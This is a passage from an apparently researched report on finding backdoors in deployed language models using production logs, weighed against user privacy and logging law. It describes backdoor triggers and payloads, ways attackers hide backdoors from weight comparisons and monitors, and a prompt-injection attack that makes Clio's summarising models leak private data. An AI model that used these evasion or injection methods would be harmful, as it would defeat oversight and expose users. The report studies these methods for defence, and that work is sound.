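On insecure code, the scanner found five of six models. The proportion is similar, but the evidence is thinner and the recovered triggers were weaker. In four cases the best fragment contained most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth it was a code fragment, ") execute('/", that did not resemble the trigger. The best fragments from the five models led to vulnerable code on 45% to 90% of test prompts. The scanner also used different signal weights and a different final test for code, so in practice its user needs a rough idea of the payload.

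The recovered trigger does not have to be exact. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Half of their fixed-output training examples were poisoned, which should make memorisation unusually strong, so a backdoor from 250 documents in a huge pre-training set may leak much less.

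A similar doubt applies to the feedback loops in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The loops revealed between zero and four of 11 trigger types in each of six models. The paper attributes these discoveries partly to the training data, in which 80% of the user messages contained triggers, so a model that imitated a user's message often wrote a trigger.

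A logged request makes scanning much easier because it already contains the trigger. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has only about 3,000 sequences of the lengths the scanner tests (two, five and ten tokens). The investigator could score those directly and skip the step that depends on memorisation.

Another approach, called model diffing, compares the suspect with the model it came from. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, start with the strongest directions in the weight difference, as the monitor in *Watch the Weights* does, but translate them into words:

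word scores = W · norm(J u)

Here u is one of the directions, and J is a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what fine-tuning taught the model to write.

The team built five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and trained one of them in two ways. They also made a second version of each that hid its effects on clean prompts, for 12 cases in total. The best method ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12. One backdoor makes the model bring up whales, and the table shows the rank of the top whale-related word for it, out of about 72,600.

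| What the method compares | Ordinary version | Version trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison, which otherwise looks like the best of the three methods. Reordering a model's internal units leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large everywhere. Reordering does not defeat the other two comparisons, but no single method resisted both tricks.

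Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two results were misleading. For an adapter that made the model obey harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A variant of the method that searches for the trigger often ranked it first or second, but it did the same for the control. Model diffing therefore shows what fine-tuning changed, but a word it suggests still has to pass the replay test. It is also less suited to insecure code, which has no single word to look for.

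Shen and colleagues trained backdoored models to output their own triggers. The model generates a phrase, a program adds it to ten prompts, and training rewards phrases that are short and often produce the payload. This requires knowing the payload, which can come from a log. But the method also requires an earlier stage that retrains the model on its fine-tuning data with questions and answers swapped. Few customers have that data, and a developer who has it could search it for the poisoned examples directly.

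A recovered trigger can be used to filter prompts. Shen and colleagues had a separate language model check each prompt for the trigger or anything similar in meaning. On five backdoors, this filter was 89% to 100% accurate, while ONION was near chance on all five. The tests used 100 triggered and 100 harmless prompts for each backdoor, so even a perfect score can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 3%, which would mean 30,000 alerts a day for the coding assistant. An exact text search would raise far fewer alerts if the trigger is a rare string, but it could miss the variants that Lelle found.

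### Other explanations for the same log entry

A strange answer can have several causes that look alike to a user.

| Explanation | What happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The prompt got around the model's safety training | Reword it and try it on other models, where jailbreaks often still work |
| Prompt injection | A file or web page told the model to produce the payload | Read the part that the deletion test picks out |
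| Poisoned chat template | The template added a hidden instruction | Replay through a clean template |
| Changed system prompt | Someone edited the standing instructions | Replay with the earlier instructions |
| Silent model update | The provider replaced the weights | Replay on the old and new weights |
| Ordinary bias | Training linked a topic with worse answers, without an attacker | Examine the training records, since replay cannot settle it |

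These tests narrow the possibilities but do not always show whether the model has a backdoor. For example, a jailbreak may happen to work on only one model. If a problem begins with a model update, the new weights might contain a backdoor or might just be worse at the task, but the investigator at least knows which training data to examine.

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case that began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI later said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier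 incident in February.

If xAI's account is right, Grok's weights did not cause the behavior. A log of only users' questions and Grok's answers could not have shown that. A log of complete prompts would have contained the new instruction, and replaying them without it should have produced normal answers. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and tighten the review process that the person who made the change had bypassed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company was setting up a round-the-clock team to handle incidents its automated systems miss.

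Ordinary bias is harder to rule out, as CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 shows. As an investigator would, its researchers ran the open weights directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the result, and tried the same prompts on other companies' models. In a follow-up test, they asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community and, for comparison, one for a football fan club. The Uyghur site left its administration page open to anyone, and 35% of the repeated attempts stored passwords with weak protection or none. The football site's flaws were much milder.

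The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the code just before the refusal. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

None of this shows that anyone intended the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have led the model to associate certain names with negative traits, which then affected the code it writes. The size of the effect fits that explanation better than a planted backdoor. The Tibet prompt raised the share of vulnerable answers by eight percentage points, while Phi-4-mini's deliberate backdoor raised it by more than 70. But an attacker might choose a weak effect to avoid notice,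 and only DeepSeek's training records could show whether this one was deliberate.

### Has monitoring caught a real backdoor?

Neither case involved a backdoor in a deployed language model that was first discovered through production logs. Grok's answers appeared in public, and xAI attributed them to an edited prompt. CrowdStrike found the pattern in DeepSeek-R1 by writing its own test prompts, starting from political topics it expected to matter.

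The evidence for these methods comes mostly from backdoors that researchers planted, often in tests where they already knew the payload. It shows that an investigator with a complete log and the model's weights could confirm a simple backdoor, but it is weak evidence of how often a real operator would do so. Published incidents are also a poor guide to how often operators confirm backdoors, because a company that traced an insecure answer to a poisoned adapter might delete the adapter and tell only the affected customers.

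## Do methods that protect users' privacy hide rare triggered events?

An investigator can confirm a backdoor by replaying a request only if someone kept its full text, which often contains private information. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and divorces. Users of coding assistants paste in unreleased source code, database passwords and sometimes real customer records, which concern people who have never used the service. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) ran an automated check on 5,000 raw conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

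Deleting names does not make a conversation anonymous, because the remaining details may fit only one person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) generated 100 realistic medical chats about invented patients and told language models to summarise them without personal details. The Claude model they tested still included the patient's disease in 49% of the summaries, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. A colleague who already knows someone's age and one symptom could learn a lot from such a summary.

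### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, places and all other proper nouns.
2. Clio converts the answers into embeddings and sorts them into clusters of similar requests.
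3. It drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model scores each description for privacy, and Clio removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see only the clusters that remain. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 19,500 invented chats whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% of them to the right broad topic. The figure was 84% for a second set about harmful subjects. Private information appeared in 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the coding assistant's operator could process a full day's traffic for about $490.

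These results are good for learning what people commonly do with a model, but nearly every step can hide the coding assistant's trigger. The first model might summarise the triggered request as "the user asked for a function that looks up an order", omitting the trigger. If the trigger is a company's name or a city, the rule against proper nouns removes it. The summary then joins thousands of others about databases, and the description of that cluster will not mention one odd request.

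The operator could add a question about whether the answer contains a security hole, and the triggered requests might then form a separate cluster. But if the minimum size is 50 conversations, the figure Annamalai and colleagues use, Clio would keep that cluster only after about 50 days of complete traffic. If the attacker sends every trigger from one account, Clio would never keep the cluster, because it also requires a minimum number of accounts.

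Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because knowing it could help someone work out how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

Clio is better suited to detecting a date trigger that changes every answer at once. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes newer telemetry that samples conversations every day. This telemetry could reveal such a change quickly if one of its questions covered code quality.

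### What Anthropic changes for safety work

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, but with much weaker privacy protection. It switches off the minimum sizes and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

This version of Clio found a network of automated accounts generating text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that judged each one separately would have missed the network. Clio also found accounts that used one elaborate prompt for explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Anthropic ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections, to look for problems nobody had predicted.

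Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's other safety monitors. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the monitors flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the monitors had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of explicit text.

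All three abuse cases involved many similar conversations. Clio might therefore catch an attacker who uses the same wording to trigger a backdoor from hundreds of accounts. It would probably group a single triggered request with ordinary ones, even with the minimum cluster sizes switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reported that three outside research groups had each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could make the tool sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Someone investigating a backdoor with this tool would have the same difficulty, and would also have no prompt to replay.

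Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. The higher minimum should improve privacy, but it will also hide larger groups of triggered requests.

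### An attack on the minimum cluster size

Annamalai and colleagues showed that a minimum cluster size does not always protect individuals either. Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. If the minimum is 50, the attacker writes 49 chats that resemble the one the target probably wrote, and hides instructions in them for Clio's models to reveal the disease. If the target's chat joins the cluster, the total reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description that names the disease. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster.

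The team tested this on a local copy of Clio, mixing each target chat into 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. When the attacker guessed only in cases where a description named a disease, the attack recovered the disease from 65% of the target chats with Qwen models and 17% with Claude models, and at least 98% of the guesses were right. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attack worked on only 2% of the targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Models acting as privacy auditors failed to detect major leaks.

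Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know the study's design. Anthropic's argument seems stronger for now, given the 2% result, but it depends on the amount of traffic and on keeping the study's plans secret.

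The attack also matters for backdoor detection because it shows that text in a log can control a model that reads it. In a stealthier version, the planted chats made the description look like a request for a paper on covid-19 and another disease. An attacker could try the same method to make a monitor describe a triggered request as harmless. The experiments did not test this, but operators who use a language model to review logs should expect it.

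### What differential privacy allows a monitor to see

Exact counts can reveal details of a single conversation even without an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which user frustration is reported as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was "high". Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing.

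Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Let M be the program that produces the published result, and let x and x′ be two logs that differ by one conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results E,

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The term δ allows a small chance of exceeding the limit, and is zero in the strictest version.

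This definition limits every possible monitor that sees only the published result. Let E be the results that raise an alarm, x a log with one triggered conversation, and x′ the same log without it. The probability on the left is then the monitor's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, here measured per published result. With δ at zero,

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

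If ε is 1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the detection rate is at most 2.7%. No test can do better, because the definition of differential privacy holds for every set of results.

With k triggered conversations, the operator can imagine adding them to the log one at a time. Each addition multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε). For five conversations at ε = 1, this gives a limit of 148%, which is useless. Applying the definition to the results that do not raise an alarm, with the two logs swapped, gives another limit:

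detection rate ≤ 1 − e^(−kε) × (1 − false-positive rate)

The monitor has to satisfy both. The table gives the lower limit for ε = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate. It also shows what an operator could achieve by publishing one noisy count of the conversations that contain a certain string, assuming the string appears only in triggered conversations. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a standard choice, and the alarm goes off when the noisy count exceeds 3.9.

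| Triggered conversations | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate with a noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |

The coding assistant's trigger would therefore be nearly undetectable after one day but would probably show up after five. This assumes that somebody chose to count the right string before knowing it was a trigger.

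If nobody listed the string in advance, δ limits the chance that it appears in the published results. A string that is in no conversation cannot appear there, so a single conversation containing it can make it appear with a probability of at most δ. Suppose δ is one in a million and ε is still 1. With five such conversations, the limit is only 86 in a million, and it does not pass 50% until there are 14. The operator would need at least two weeks of triggers for an even chance of seeing an unknown string.

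Protecting all of a user's conversations together, instead of each one separately, would hide even more. Liu and colleagues protect single conversations and leave user-level protection as an open problem. With user-level protection, all the triggers from one account would count as a single change to the log, so the limit would stay at 2.7% however many the attacker sent.

Their system, Urania, applies differential privacy to a process like Clio's. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres, measures the clusters and counts keywords from a fixed list. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone. In tests on public chats, with a combined ε of 16 across the three steps, Urania covered 72% of the topics found by a version of Clio without differential privacy. With stronger privacy, at a combined ε of 4, it covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from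 about 3,700 to 300.

At ε = 16, e^ε is about 9 million, so the formal guarantee barely limits what a monitor could learn about one conversation. The practical protection may be much stronger. Ted's *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy consultant's blog, reports that Urania resisted the *CLIOPATRA* attack much better than Clio did, even at ε = 25. But noise that protects patients from an attacker would probably also hide a single trigger from an operator who does not know what to look for.

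### What other methods leave for an investigator

Differential privacy limits what a system publishes, so a monitor can still read every prompt before the system adds noise, and can block a dangerous command immediately. But an alert that identifies one request cannot give that request differential privacy, so an operator who wants such alerts has to protect users another way.

| Method | What the operator stores | What an investigator can do with one triggered request |
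|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Text without names, places or passwords | Replay it, unless redaction removed the trigger |
| Hashing | A fingerprint of each word | Check for known strings |
| Scoring in memory | Full text of flagged requests only | Replay it if the monitor flagged it |
| Short retention with holds | Everything for a few weeks, and flagged requests for longer | Replay it before the deadline, or later if flagged |
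| Sealed logs | Everything, in encrypted form | Replay it once the conditions for opening the log are met |
| Confidential hardware | Encrypted text that only approved programs can read | Whatever the approved programs allow |
| Monitoring on the device | Totals from many devices | Ask the user for the local record |

Redaction preserves some triggers and removes others. It would leave a formal tone or a sentence structure intact, but it removes the kinds of details used as triggers in earlier experiments, such as a mention of Reykjavik, a block of network addresses and a file path containing "anthropic". An operator who replays a redacted prompt without its trigger could wrongly conclude that the model has no backdoor. The operator can reduce this risk by replacing each detail with a label and keeping the originals in a separate, encrypted file.

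Hashing the whole prompt lets an investigator find only exact copies of a prompt they already have. Hashing each word separately is more useful because the operator can test, as with ordinary words, whether any hash appears unusually often alongside vulnerable code. They can then wait for a live request that contains the same hash. This still misses triggers that depend on style or word order. It also protects users less than it seems to, because a thief could hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into every hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

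Scoring requests in memory and storing only those the monitor flags protects users' privacy only if false alerts are rare. At a false-positive rate of 15%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would store 150,000 of them. The operator would also have no record of any triggered request that the monitor missed.

When logs are kept only briefly, a few extra days can make a large difference. The statistical test for vulnerable code needed about seven triggered requests. If they arrive at random, once a day on average, a one-week log has a 55% chance of containing seven, and a two-week log has a 99% chance. But two weeks may not help a customer who discovers a database theft three months later, because the operator will have deleted the request unless a monitor flagged it.

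Sealed logs keep the evidence of rare triggered events. The operator could encrypt each day's log with a separate key and divide the key between its security team and an outside auditor, so that neither can open the log alone. Deleting the key later makes the log unreadable. Sealed logs suit an investigation that starts with a complaint about a particular request. A search for unknown patterns would require opening all the logs, so the operator would have to run it before sealing them.

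### Confidential hardware and monitoring on the device

Software in a protected area of a processor can search text that staff cannot read. This area, called a trusted execution environment, encrypts a program's memory and can prove to outsiders which program is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google built this way. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs on protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Outsiders can check the approved programs in a public record, and analysts see only differentially private totals. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes the system's use for Google's Recorder app.

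Cheu and colleagues' design still relies on the chip's manufacturer not colluding with the operator, and it does not yet prevent leaks through clues such as a program's running time. Google Research calls the privacy guarantee user-level, but the paper describes it as applying to each upload. Which description is right determines whether repeated requests from one account containing a rare trigger can ever become visible.

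Investigators also could not run a new monitor on requests already collected, because the list of approved programs is fixed when the data leaves the device. The system releases only noisy totals, so a single triggered request would stay hidden even if an approved program had recognised it. An operator could instead approve a monitor that releases flagged requests in full. Users whose requests were flagged would lose the formal privacy guarantee, but staff still could not browse everyone else's requests.

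Replay would also have to happen inside the protected hardware. In October 2025, support for accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, was still a planned improvement to this system. Google also has a service, Private AI Compute, that processes users' data on protected servers, where administrators cannot access running programs. The operator of such a system has to build in any monitoring before release.

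Monitoring can also happen on the user's device. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), a third-party summary of a Google post, Google wants to measure, without the content leaving the phone, how many real threats the safety classifiers on Android phones catch. A monitor on a customer's laptop could similarly stop the coding assistant from running a malicious command, save the prompt locally and send the operator only a noisy count. This could prevent the damage from a single trigger, even though the operator's totals would not reveal that trigger. However, an attacker could install the same monitor and adjust the payload until the monitor no longer flagged it.

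### The log store as a target

A central store of full text is a security risk. A year of the coding assistant's prompts and answers takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole it would have customers' code and any passwords they had pasted in, which may be what the attacker behind the backdoor wanted. Encryption and access controls reduce the risk, but the records are only useful if somebody can open them. Tamkin and colleagues say that a small number of Anthropic's employees can access conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules. Any of them could misuse that access or lose a password.

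Training on the logs creates another risk. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to implant a simple backdoor, and an attacker could send that many prompts to the coding assistant in a day. The attacker would not need to get a web page into the training data, but the prompts would still have to pass the developer's filters. For some payloads, the attacker would also have to get the model to repeat a prepared answer, so that the log recorded it as the model's output. An operator can avoid this risk by never training on the monitoring logs, but an attacker could still send the trigger so often that a monitor calibrated on the logs would classify it as normal.

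### Is it worth keeping everything?

The best argument for full logs is that a rare attack may leave no other evidence. If a backdoor fires once and steals a customer's data, one prompt and one answer may be all that connects the theft to the model. Differential privacy strengthens this argument because it hides every individual record from anyone who sees only the published statistics, so it hides a triggered request as well as a patient's unusual question.

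The best argument against full logs is that they are certain to create a privacy risk but may never be useful. To keep 365 triggered requests, the coding assistant's operator would have to store 365 million requests a year, exposing every customer to the risk of a breach. The logs would help only if someone noticed the problem, opened the right record and had access to the weights, which might never happen if the payload looked like an ordinary programming mistake.

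The argument against keeping everything seems stronger for ordinary conversations than for agents, because a small part of agents' traffic accounts for much of the danger. In the earlier example, as few as 200 of the coding assistant's million daily requests both read a file of keys and contacted a new address. Keeping the full text of those requests for a year would affect 0.02% of traffic and preserve the evidence of many of the worst attacks. To look for security holes in ordinary code, the operator could run its statistical tests on two weeks of full text and then seal or delete it.

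## Who keeps the logs, for how long, and what does the law require?

The maker of the coding assistant may want to keep two weeks of full text, but that text also passes through other companies' systems, under contracts and laws the maker did not write. An investigation may therefore depend on which company still has a copy.

### Who could notice a triggered request, and who could act on it?

With a consumer chatbot, one company usually trains the model, runs it and stores the conversations. That company can look for patterns across all its users, replay a suspicious prompt on the same weights and withdraw the model. A user sees only their own conversation, and would notice gibberish but probably not a slanted answer.

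The coding assistant's maker rents its model through a business API, so both the maker and the hosting provider handle the text. The maker knows what its product normally does and may notice an odd command sooner, but it can't inspect the weights. The host can inspect them, but under zero data retention it has access to each request only while serving it. If the host's monitor misses the trigger, the maker's log may hold the only remaining copy of the prompt. The host could still investigate if the maker sent it that prompt and the host had kept that version of the weights.

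An operator that runs an open-weight model itself can record everything and can stop using the model at once. The developer sees none of this traffic, and it can publish corrected weights but cannot recall the old ones. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking open-weight models downstream as one of the barriers to monitoring. If a trigger appears once at each of 1,000 companies, each company has only one strange answer in its logs, and no one has all 1,000 answers, which together would reveal a pattern.

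An agent working on a customer's laptop may combine one company's model, another's harness and a third's search tool. The trigger could arrive in a search result and the payload could run on the laptop, so only a party that logs the harness is likely to see both. Customers sometimes don't know that such a log exists, because their employees use AI services through personal accounts. Rao and colleagues also mention this problem.

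| Arrangement | Who could notice | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The provider, or the user if the payload is obvious | The provider |
| API with short retention | The customer and the host | The customer can block answers or change models; the host can replay requests and withdraw the model |
| API with zero retention | The customer; the host only while serving the request | The same, but the host needs the customer's copy to replay a request |
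| Open-weight model | The operator | The operator, for its own copy |
| Agent built from several services | Whoever logs the harness; the others see fragments | Each company, for its own part |

A strange answer is easier to notice than to explain. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. So even a customer with excellent logs may need the developer's help to explain a strange answer.

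### How long do providers keep the text?

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (June 2025, updated 22 October 2025) sets out the company's retention terms.

| Service | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | If a user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators choose; OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days |
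| API | OpenAI removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs prompts or answers |

OpenAI may keep text longer if the law requires it, except under zero data retention. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' new chats and coding sessions for up to five years if they allowed training on them, and for 30 days if they did not. A user's choice about training can therefore determine whether evidence of a backdoor is kept.

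Thirty days of logs is enough to find some patterns, since the coding assistant's log would contain about 30 triggered requests and the earlier test for vulnerable code needed about seven. But if the trigger arrived once a week, the log would never contain more than about four or five triggered requests at a time. The operator could run the test every month for years without detecting the backdoor, unless it saved its counts from earlier months, which it could do without keeping the conversations.

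### Can a court override a deletion policy?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work. In January 2025, the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

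On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a separate store, until further notice. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. A preservation order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but it can't recover requests that were never logged.

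The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of news websites, wherever the requests came from.

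This episode probably preserved many rare events that OpenAI would have erased, but it did little for monitoring. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations. The data could include a request from July 2025 that triggered a backdoor, but an engineer looking for backdoors couldn't search it.

The parties then argued over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes a later request for 120 million, which OpenAI answered with an offer of 20 million. The publishers accepted, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed searching the sample for keywords and handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

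Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. He found conversations relevant even if they did not reproduce articles, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers competed with the publishers in other ways. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material protected it sufficiently. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

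A random sample of this kind suits questions about common behaviour. Lee puts the number of preserved logs in the tens of billions. If there were 20 billion, a sample of 20 million would have a 0.1% chance of including any given conversation. A backdoor that had fired 365 times would have about a 31% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. A keyword search would do better if the investigator already knew the trigger, but would probably find nothing otherwise.

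Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order, that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and that heavy redaction made the 20-million sample "unusable". OpenAI says that it complied with the order to produce the sample and that its redactions were meant to protect users.

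The News Plaintiffs quote a May 2025 declaration in which OpenAI said it had no mechanism for searching a large set of conversation logs for specific content and would have to build one. In *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), a lawyer for some of the newspapers says the company misrepresented its search abilities for two years. Whoever is right, an operator that stores every conversation but cannot search them could replay a request that a customer complained about, but could not look for patterns or find other victims of a backdoor.

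### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep those logs. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each has to keep only the logs it controls, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

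The Act's Annex III lists stand-alone uses that can count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and controlling borders. AI built into regulated products can also count as high-risk. A general coding assistant would normally be in neither group, so these articles would not require its maker to log anything. That could change if an employer used it to evaluate programmers' performance. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to track and report serious incidents, but it sets no minimum period for keeping logs.

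None of the three logging duties applies yet, even to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to stand-alone (Annex III) systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products and explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. The amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, Slovenia's telecoms regulator.

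### Would the required logs be enough to investigate a backdoor?

Article 12 defines the events to be logged by their purpose, which is to help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it after release. The article does not mention full prompts, standing instructions, hashes of the weights or sampling settings, all of which an investigator would want for a replay. A provider might reasonably think that logging times, outcomes and version numbers is enough.

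There is a good argument that some providers should record more. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. A provider that considers poisoning a realistic risk would struggle to meet that requirement with a log that never contains the trigger. This is an inference from two articles, and a provider could read them more narrowly.

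The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Their logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. This would preserve the evidence if a backdoor made the system mistake an innocent person for a suspect. But an attacker might instead make the system miss someone on the list who wears a certain pair of glasses. Without a match, the minimum log would not have to include the image with the trigger.

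A six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to investigate some backdoors. If a recruitment model favours any CV that contains a secret phrase, the company using it may not become suspicious until several of the people it hired have performed badly, perhaps a year later. By then it could lawfully have deleted the logs of the first cases.

### How do these duties fit with data protection law?

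Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data must be relevant and limited to what its purpose requires (data minimisation). An operator must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no general retention period, so an operator has to choose a purpose and a period and be able to justify both.

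The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, so it does not override these rules. An organisation can often comply with both laws by keeping some parts of the log longer than others. A bank could keep times, model versions and decisions for six months or more, but delete applicants' supporting documents sooner if it no longer needed them. That would satisfy data minimisation, but the deleted documents could include the one that contained the backdoor's trigger.

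For systems outside the high-risk category, such as the coding assistant, an operator usually has to rely on its own legitimate interests to justify keeping logs. The GDPR's recitals accept network and information security as such an interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. An operator should find it fairly easy to justify keeping flagged requests for an open investigation, but much harder to justify keeping every conversation for years in case someone invents a better detector.

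In 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended that organisations generally keep security logs for between six months and a year. The recommendation covered records of who had viewed or changed data. Full conversations reveal far more, so the recommendation does not show that keeping prompts for a year would be acceptable.

Users can also ask an operator to erase their data, but the GDPR makes exceptions for data the operator needs for legal claims or to comply with EU or national law. An attacker could use the right to erasure to remove evidence, so an operator should check whether the data is part of an investigation before deleting it.

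### What do security standards ask for?

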